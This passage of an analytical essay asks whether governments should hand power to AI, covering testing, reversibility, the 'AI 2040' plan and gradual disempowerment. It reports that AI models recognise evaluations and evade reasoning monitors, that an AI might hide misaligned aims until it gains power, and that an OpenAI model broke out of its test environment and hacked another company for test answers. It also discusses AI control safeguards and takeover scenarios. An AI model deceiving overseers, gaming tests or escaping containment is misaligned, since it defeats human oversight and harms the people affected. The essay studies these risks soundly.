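Landemore also thinks legitimacy of this kind rests on reasons people can relate to and evaluate. An assembly that heard the whole case for AI rule might be more favourable or more hostile to it than the Blue Rose respondents were. If it approved, supporters of a handover would have much better evidence than any poll has given them, but they would still need an actual vote.

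## Could a handover be tested and reversed?

Before voting for an AI government, people would want to know how anyone had checked it, and whether they could get rid of it if the check was wrong. In Scott Alexander's God model, people need only determine "to our own satisfaction" (a phrase Teslo quotes) that the AI is fully aligned. But people can be satisfied and still be mistaken. The US Securities and Exchange Commission looked into Bernard Madoff's business several times without discovering the fraud.

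### How would anyone know?

A new antibiotic is fairly easy to test because bacteria don't behave differently when a researcher is watching. Cars proved harder to test when Volkswagen sold diesels with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on for it. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which researchers discovered only by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

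Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, fears that an AI could start doing something similar by itself. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 80,000 Hours interview, he describes an AI that realises its aims differ from its makers' and hides this until it no longer needs to. Just as a realistic test of the cars meant driving them on the road, a realistic test of an AI ruler would mean giving it power, and by then it might be too late.

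Today's models already make tests harder to interpret. In "Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra found more signs that the model could recognise an evaluation, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026). A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, so the findings don't show that the model behaved well only because it was being tested, but the scores alone can't rule that out.

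An AI ruler would also face situations it wasn't trained for. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But in "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. When they instead trained models on cases like those in the test, the test scores improved but the results of separate audits didn't. So training can carry over to new situations, but a high test score may only mean that the model has learned the test.

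Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity, would avoid some of these problems. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. But according to Lindsey's update, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A country shouldn't rely mainly on them to choose a permanent government if their makers wouldn't do so to supervise a chatbot.

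An AI that governed for a century would presumably design its own successors, so it would have to get them right too. Suppose each new version has a 99% chance of keeping the good values of the one before. The chance that those values survive fifty versions is then about 61% (0.99^50). The summary *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* sets out a stricter standard, taken from rough notes on alignment. The first AI should be aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors better in all these respects, so that mistakes shrink over time. But testing one model can't establish that mistakes will keep shrinking across a whole line of successors.

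AIs that do AI research might find better tests. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes him as expecting that people who work with AIs on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers, when the honest answer is likely that they should back off. Soares may be too pessimistic, but a researcher who has spent ten years and billions of dollars on a method will find it hard to conclude that it doesn't work.

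The evidence from 2026 justifies giving AI many jobs in which people can check the results, but it falls far short of showing that any model is fully aligned.

### What is a way back worth?

If nobody can be certain, it matters a great deal whether people can undo a mistake. In an invented example covering the next hundred years, human rule is worth 1 a year, good AI rule 1.3 and bad AI rule 0, which gives totals of 100, 130 and 0. The chance that the AI is good is p.

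If the handover is permanent, it pays only when:

130 × p > 100, so p must be above about 77%

Now suppose people can remove a bad AI after five years and go back to governing themselves. They lose five years and keep ninety-five, so a bad AI leaves them with 95:

130 × p + 95 × (1 − p) > 100, so p must be above about 14%

A way back turns a gamble that needs better than three chances in four into one that needs only one in seven. This is a strong argument for trying out AI government, as long as the way back is real. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

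| What happens | Chance of a good AI needed |
|---|---|
| Nobody can ever remove a bad AI | 77% |
| People remove a bad AI after five years | 14% |
| Removal after five years, but people also dismiss half of all good AIs by mistake | 24% |
| Removal after five years, but bad rule is worth −1 a year | 25% |
| Removal after five years, but human rule is worth only 0.8 afterwards | 44% |
| Removal after five years, but people never notice half of all bad AIs | 64% |

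The most damaging mistake would be failing to notice a bad AI. Power cuts and hospital queues would probably expose an incompetent one. A patient and deceitful AI, however, would have every reason to govern well during a five-year trial and change its behaviour once people had made its position permanent. Voters would therefore need to keep the power to dismiss it for as long as it governed.

They should also be quick to use that power. Dismissing half of all good AIs by mistake raises the required chance only to 24%, because people then go back to a government that was tolerable. A strong suspicion should therefore be enough, even though parliaments normally want solid proof before they sack somebody who is doing well.

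Bad rule could easily be worth less than 0. If 0 is a world with nothing good or bad in it, a government that tortured its subjects would be well below that. If bad rule is worth −1 a year and people never notice half of all bad AIs, the required chance rises to about 78%, which is higher than for the permanent handover in the first row. If a bad AI killed everyone in its third year, nobody would be left to remove it in the fifth. The example also understates the loss from extinction because it stops counting after a century.

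### From advice to final control

A handover could happen in stages. A health ministry could start by asking an AI how to divide the ministry's money among hospitals, while the minister still decides. If that goes well, the AI could make the decisions, and the minister could overrule it or switch it off. Eventually parliament could take away the minister's power to overrule it.

A gradual handover would expose many ordinary mistakes. If the AI kept overlooking rural hospitals' need for ambulances, somebody would probably notice while it was only giving advice. But a good record at the first two steps is weaker evidence of how the AI would behave at the last, because until then it could always be removed. An official who is honest only because auditors visit every month has the same record as one who would be honest without audits.

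Each step could also be harder to reverse than it looks. Even an AI that only advises has a lot of influence if it writes all the briefings, because the minister chooses among options it has selected. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo warns that subtle bias in chatbots could swing elections without anyone detecting it. If voters got most of their information from the AI, it could influence the vote on whether to keep it. A country could reduce this risk by funding an independent statistics office and buying a second AI from another company to criticise the first.

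Once the AI makes the decisions, the people who previously made them retire or get out of practice, as the Polish endoscopists may have done. Lost skills can be recovered if someone still knows how to teach them. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, after years of relying on satellites, partly because the navy worried about attacks on GPS. Navigating by the stars still worked the same way, but a health service that an AI had redesigned for twenty years might be unrecognisable to the people who once ran it.

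A country can also come to depend on an arrangement that it is legally free to leave. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected the terms of an international bailout. About a week later their government accepted terms at least as harsh, because otherwise Greece would probably have had to leave the euro, and it had no other currency ready. A parliament would be in much the same position if it could remove its AI only by closing the hospitals for six months.

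As a precaution, people could practise governing without the AI for one month every year. In the invented example, this would lose about 2.5 points out of 130 over a century. If it kept human rule from falling to 0.8, people would need about a 15% chance that the AI was good, instead of 44%. Ministers would hate the practice month, since they would have to explain why things got worse each time.

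People could also reach the last step without deciding to. The notes behind the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* predict that AI companies, under pressure from competitors, won't hand over deliberately but will keep building more capable AIs until people are too slow to follow what is going on. The notes recommend measuring how close that point is and then making a choice. Mowshowitz mentions a related proposal from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which wants governments to get reports on how much AI companies have automated their own work. The problem would be similar in government, so a ministry could publish the same kind of figure, such as how many of last year's decisions a human could have explained.

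### The handover in "AI 2040"

The most detailed plan for a handover so far is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026. It is a story about what governments should do, though Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't expect them to do it. AI Futures Project calls it the "least bad plan we currently know of". *AI 2040* predicts that if the present race continues, it will end in extinction or with a tiny group, perhaps one person, commanding the world's only army of superintelligences.

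In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down. Companies publish their AI research so that others can catch up, and nearly all AI chips go into data centres that both countries can inspect. In the mid-2030s, development pauses when AIs are about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and vast numbers of them spend years working on alignment.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who helped write the plan but speaks only for himself there, explains safeguards meant to work even if the AIs are hostile. The data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor the models and report anything suspicious to people, while other teams keep trying to break the security. Alexander doesn't think these safeguards would contain a superintelligence, so the plan doesn't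 build one until later. They might not contain a genius-level AI either. According to 80,000 Hours, an OpenAI model has already used unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company to look for the answers to its test.

In the story, people give the AIs what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government once they are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040. Presidents and party leaders still make everyday policy, but the AIs get the final say over the things that could end civilisation. If someone attempts a coup and tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says that if the AIs want until 2100 to be sure it is safe, people should give them that time.

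This is much closer to Alexander's Kemalist AI than to God, but the sovereignty layer would have to be larger than it sounds. The AI would need some power over the army to prevent coups, and over the data centres to prevent secret AI projects. It would also have the Kemalist guardian's power to decide when to step in. If a president sent troops into a city after a disputed election, for example, the AI would have to decide whether this was a coup, and the president's supporters and opponents would disagree about the answer.

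Kokotajlo lists reversibility among the plan's four principles, but he applies it to the deal between the two countries. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing it, so that neither would start a new race with far more computing power than before. That is a sensible precaution, but it wouldn't get the missiles back from an AI that turned out to be bad. Before the handover, the plan does allow the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

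Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. If that left an 85% chance of a good AI, a permanent handover would meet the 77% threshold in the invented example, but only by an uncomfortably small margin. If bad rule were worth −1 a year, the threshold would rise to 87%.

In the Alignment Forum discussion *ai 2040 plan a*, one of the plan's authors says that by the end of the story people should mostly be handing off to the AIs, which might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems. The author concedes that making AIs that good at philosophy may be very difficult, and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully. Richard Ngo, who critiqued drafts of the plan, would prefer a slower handover, and Mowshowitz reports that the plan's authors would too.

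### Human rule can go wrong as well

The invented example is unfair to AI in one respect, because it assumes that human rule will be worth 1 every year for a century. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The world isn't safe under human rule if avoiding nuclear war can depend on which officer is on duty.

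If human rule carries a 1% chance each year of a nuclear war or some other disaster that makes the rest of the century worthless, its expected value falls from 100 to about 63. A permanent handover then has the higher expected value if the chance of a good AI is above about 49%. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, that threshold rises to about 73%. Nobody knows the real risk. Both calculations assume that a good AI would remove the risk completely, and that changing who governs is the only way to reduce the risk from nuclear weapons. But governments could also keep fewer weapons, or require more people to agree before a launch.

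Dictatorship is the other great danger of human rule. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and most North Koreans have never lived under anyone else. But human dictators die, and they need other people to obey them. Nicolae Ceaușescu's rule collapsed within days when the Romanian army changed sides in December 1989. A bad AI ruler with robot soldiers would not die or need people to obey it.

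But a human dictator could have robot soldiers too, and AI could help him live much longer. This is a large part of what frightens AI Futures Project, and it gives supporters of a handover their best reply. If the choice is between a kind AI and a tyrant with an army of AIs, most people should take the kind AI. However, anyone with enough power to stop the tyrant and install the AI could also keep that power divided among several countries, as the plan tries to do for about a decade.

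Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard, wants people to keep control permanently. According to Mowshowitz, he wants aligned AIs to help people monitor other AIs and to stay ahead of them, so that no misaligned AI becomes capable enough to endanger the world. But Barak thinks the current path leads to a quick loss of control. Changing course would require limiting how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to do that.

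The risks of human rule also affect how long it makes sense to wait. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the danger from AI falls as alignment research continues, while the cumulative risk from threats AI might have prevented, such as engineered pandemics, grows. He thinks this justifies a delay of decades but not centuries.

Suppose the chance that the AI in the invented example is good has reached 85%. If human rule is perfectly safe, delaying a permanent handover for a year is worthwhile as long as the year's research raises that chance by at least a tenth of a percentage point. If human rule has a 1% chance of disaster each year, the research has to add nearly a whole point. A country that cut its risk of nuclear war could therefore justify spending longer checking its AI.

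## Is power already passing to AI, and is it inevitable?

Many people in the AI industry expect AI to end up in charge whether or not anybody chooses it. Dean Ball, who runs a small OpenAI team on the future of institutions and used to advise the White House on AI, calls this "the silent consensus". According to the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he described it as the view that AI will become more intelligent than people, which will make it better at running companies and governments, and so it will take more and more control of both. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October, Ball says the views are his own, not necessarily OpenAI's.

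Ball told his audience that he despises this view. He also said that people hold it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. Much of the argument that began in November confused these two reasons.

### Who wants a handover?

The figure people usually cite is Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the big companies supports a handover to AI. This is one newcomer's impression, and Parekh and Williams both repeat it without adding evidence. It also counts people who are resigned to a handover but don't favor it. One AI developer, for example, told Teslo that a handover wasn't his preferred outcome, but that superintelligence is something "we cannot stop at this point".

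The argument became a public row on 25 November, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) appeared in Axios. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic said that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

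Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to hand decisions over to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to the humans in them. But he has said there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

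Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he said the report blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is fair, and most of the remarks Mills collected are about tasks. Axios stood by its report.

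Mowshowitz called the Axios framing uncharitable at best, and confirmed that the denial matches Amodei's earlier public statements. Williams doesn't believe the denial. He argues that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh, for example, lists the co-founder Tom Brown as expecting a "handoff". But Brown's expectations are better evidence about the company than about what Amodei wants, which they reveal poorly, since a chief executive who opposes a handover might still employ many people who are working towards one.

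Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Ball and Sam Altman work for OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and Mowshowitz thinks that what the Axios report attributes to "top AI executives" is mostly a claim OpenAI often spreads. Alexandr Wang, who wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", runs AI at Meta. Anthropic had a motive too, because few shareholders want to hear that their investment is helping to end self-government. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Amodei issued his denial a week after the company's record stock market debut.

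People at both companies reject the idea. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 to lead alignment research at Anthropic, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI have both disavowed the silent consensus. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports that Amodei also called government by AI a "terrible idea".

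If the rivals all mean what they say, they disagree about much less than the headlines suggest. Amodei had a point when he complained that executives who talk about human control aren't building anything different. Lovely makes the same complaint about Amodei, arguing that democratic control of AI is incompatible with building machines to replace people. That criticism can hold even if everyone is sincere, because a company can oppose a handover and still make products that bring one closer.

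### How power could pass without anyone deciding

The fullest account of how this might happen is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit (who also wrote the essay on why successionism spreads), Raymond Douglas and colleagues. In its scenario, power could pass to AI even if every system does exactly what its owner asks.

The first part is about competition. Suppose one bank lets an AI approve business loans in seconds, while another keeps a committee that meets weekly. If the AI's loans are just as sound, borrowers will go to the first bank, and the second will have to copy it or shrink, even though nobody at either bank wants to disempower humanity.

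How long this takes depends on how large the advantage is. In an invented economy, firms that AI runs make up 10% of output and grow by 8% a year, while the rest grow by 3%. The AI-run firms start at one ninth of the size of the others and produce half of all output after:

ln 9 / ln(1.08 / 1.03) ≈ 46 years

If the AI-run firms grow by 20% a year instead, they get there in about 14 years. This can happen without any manager in the other firms changing her mind. But if a tax or a regulation removed the difference in growth, the AI-run firms' share would stay at 10% indefinitely.

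The second part is about why institutions look after people. They do so partly because people have votes and rights, and partly because institutions need them. Income and payroll taxes on individuals supply more than four fifths of US federal revenue, so the government loses money when people are too ill or too badly educated to work. Generals need soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the tax and machines did the policing, a government could neglect people and lose much less by it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, where rulers who don't depend on taxing their citizens have less reason to listen to them.

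People would still have the vote, but they would be using it against companies that have far more money for lobbying and might own the AI systems people get their news from. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the economy, culture and the state would all drift away from human control at once, so people couldn't use one to correct the others.

### How strong is the mechanism?

The argument from competition works much better for banks than for countries, because competition drives bad banks out of business but rarely eliminates a country with a slow government. Swiss citizens vote on national questions several times a year, which is a very inefficient way to make policy, yet Switzerland is one of the richest countries in the world. A state that kept humans in its ministries might grow more slowly than its neighbours for decades and still survive.

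War is the exception, because an army that waits for a human to approve each shot could lose to one that doesn't, and the loser may not get another chance. Mills reports that Amodei told CBS fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its enemies deployed them first. Amodei says he opposes a handover, but his reasoning here follows the same logic as *Gradual Disempowerment*.

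Norway complicates the comparison with oil states. It found oil in 1969, put much of the money into a public fund, and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. It already had strong institutions, which suggests that rules written before the wealth arrives can last. But Norway still needed its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and no country has tested what happens when a state doesn't need its people at all.

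On Windows on Theory, Barak objects that markets can't simply force people to cede control, because the economy is ultimately about what humans value. Gold is worth a lot because other people want it, and AI may change what people want in ways nobody can predict. This objection holds as long as people have money to spend, which depends on who owns the machines. Markets respond to what buyers will pay for, so if most of the income goes to a few owners, or to firms that buy mainly from other firms, markets will respond very little to what everyone else wants.

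People might also notice what was happening and vote to stop it, perhaps with AI advisers to warn them. But noticing may not be enough, because no single bank or army could stop it alone. Voters would need a rule that bound all the banks, or all the armies, at the same time.

### Has it started?

Ball argues that believers in the consensus have overestimated how fast AI displaces people. He says that if someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is.

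According to The Harvard Crimson, he pointed to how well the labour market has withstood rapid advances in AI. That is a fair reply to anyone who expected mass unemployment by now.

Layoffs that companies blame on AI are harder to interpret. Some firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and layoff counts don't include firms that stop hiring graduates.

A slow start is weak evidence about how a transition will end, though. Railways arrived in the United States around 1830, and for most of a century the country needed more and more horses to carry goods to and from the stations. The number of horses and mules peaked at about 26 million during the First World War. By 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had spread, it had fallen to about three million.

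Unemployment is also a poor measure of power. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing, according to The Straits Times, that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next. The company still employs engineers, and they can still switch Claude off. But Anthropic would then fall behind OpenAI within months, so it has little practical freedom to take the work back.

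Amodei doesn't think it would be safe for Claude to build successive models without supervision. He says "we may want limits" on AI that improves itself, but hasn't said where they should be. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that in five to twenty years nobody will understand finance or politics any more. People could then lose control of both even if every human official kept their job.

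Work is certainly passing to AI, and in a few companies so is some practical control. Political power mostly isn't passing to AI yet; the AI on Albania's cabinet list, for example, can't decide who wins a government tender.

### Does "it will happen" support "it should"?

Nick Land and the founders of e/acc treat the rise of machine intelligence as something like a law of nature, but whether we should welcome it is a separate question. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley conflated the two questions in a November post, reproduced by Parekh, which said that many in AI believe humanity "should—or inevitably will" give up control.

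The forecast still matters to ethics. If nobody can prevent a handover, nobody has a duty to prevent it, and the sensible question is which handover would be least bad. The man Teslo met reasoned this way, and his reasoning holds if the forecast is true. People who believe the forecast may also be helping to make it true.

Imagine two AI companies that must each decide whether to pause or race. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for your company:

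| | The other company pauses | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 8 | 3 |

Both companies do best if both pause. But suppose you think there is a chance q that the other will race. Pausing is the better choice only when:

10 × (1 − q) > 8 × (1 − q) + 3 × q, so q must be below 40%

If each company thinks the other is 30% likely to race, both pause, but if each thinks 50%, both race and each concludes that it was right about the other. Only their expectations differ between the two cases. Land's group at Warwick used the word "hyperstition" for fictions that make themselves real, and a widely shared belief in an unstoppable race could be one.

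Something like a transfer of power to AI may be under way. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo says that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon argues that betting on machines has been the best predictor of success for decades, and that organisations end up speeding up AI whatever their aims.

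Roon's remark points to a less hopeful version of the table. If the 8 is changed to 12, racing against a company that has paused becomes the best result. Each company then does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do, so persuading people to be less fatalistic achieves nothing. Ball's lecture could do some good under the original table, but under this one only a government rule that penalizes racing would help. Nobody knows which table describes the AI companies, and the answer may differ from one company to the next.

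### What else could people do?

Barak wants to keep AI's power dispersed, as the hackers of the 1970s hoped to do with computers. He distrusts the argument that safety requires control by a careful few. He points out that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and that the surveillance Edward Snowden exposed was aimed at real terrorists, but he thinks that in hindsight the loss of freedom wasn't worth it. He also doubts that a central authority would ever give up its power, since power concentrated by a revolution tends to stay concentrated.

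Giving many people access to AI would be a good defence against a dictator, but a much worse one against the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is driven by competition. Parekh hopes for billions of AIs working for eight billion people, but a billion AIs working for rival owners could push people out of decisions faster than one AI would. Wide access also helps criminals. In October, one hacker used AI agents to break into more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson.

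Ball wants people to use AI to become more capable themselves, "not a transhuman, but a man expanded". He also thinks the industry lacks a positive vision of future institutions. In August, Ball (2026) launched his team's blog with *Introducing Intelligence Age*. The blog is about how to restructure free society so that it preserves individual rights and agency. It opens with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" are enough to hold back power, which is the right worry to start from.

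It is unclear whether an expanded human would still contribute anything. Grandmasters used to improve on chess programs' play, but they no longer do. Ball conceded at Harvard that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". That makes his alternative depend on a contest he can't be sure people will win.

Hughes proposes improving human beings gradually and democratically, and keeping what he calls a strict immigration policy for machine minds. The timing is a problem because a new medical treatment can take more than ten years to reach patients, while AI companies now release several models a year. The policy would therefore have to hold for generations.

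Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which they published on 30 November, they say that the aim of empowering people is a reason both to keep building AI and to set such a limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

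In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a company that had to demonstrate its safeguards before every step would at least carry the burden of proof. But the limits are meant to be "evolving", and a limit that moves whenever a company is ready to pass it does little to constrain that company.

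It is also unclear what they would measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's published scores are for base models, before the training that teaches them to carry out tasks, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they run a company. Perplexity is also a poor way to compare models with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were already worse at this than quite small models, which were clearly not superintelligent.

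Some people would rather not build superintelligence at all. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. A program that predicts how proteins fold, for example, may be highly intelligent but is too narrow to run a government ministry. Aguirre would allow powerful tools but forbid systems that combine all three qualities at a high level. He would enforce this mainly by limiting the computing power used to train or run a model.

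Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. He thinks very strong forces will push towards a handover once superintelligence exists, and that every known alternative at that point looks even worse. As he puts it, "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". AI companies that reject a handover while building superintelligence therefore owe the public an account of what they will do instead, and neither Altman nor Amodei has given a detailed one.

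Not building superintelligence is the only one of these proposals that would reliably prevent a superintelligent ruler, provided everyone complied. Its weakness is that some might cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Data centres are easier to find than germs because they use as much electricity as a city. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and looking for smaller sites. Systems could also move between Aguirre's categories, since a programmer can often turn a capable general tool into an autonomous agent by letting it act on its own answers.

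A ban on superintelligence would also give up its possible benefits. If superintelligence would have cured cancer ten years sooner, people would die who might have lived. And a ban wouldn't stop ordinary AI, well short of superintelligence, from replacing the workers whom governments depend on. The tools Aguirre would permit could replace many of them. The story in *AI 2040* includes a pause and then a handover of part of government, meant to keep the benefits, so opponents of any handover can't rely on it.

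Governments could take a less drastic step than a ban and require that humans always keep control of AI. A law can bind all the companies in a market at once, which no single company can do.

But "human control" could mean almost as little as "evolving limits", because an official who approves whatever the computer recommends is only nominally in control. Michigan's officials were involved in many of the state's false fraud findings.

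Independent inspectors could strengthen such a law by checking how often officials overrule an AI and whether they were right to.
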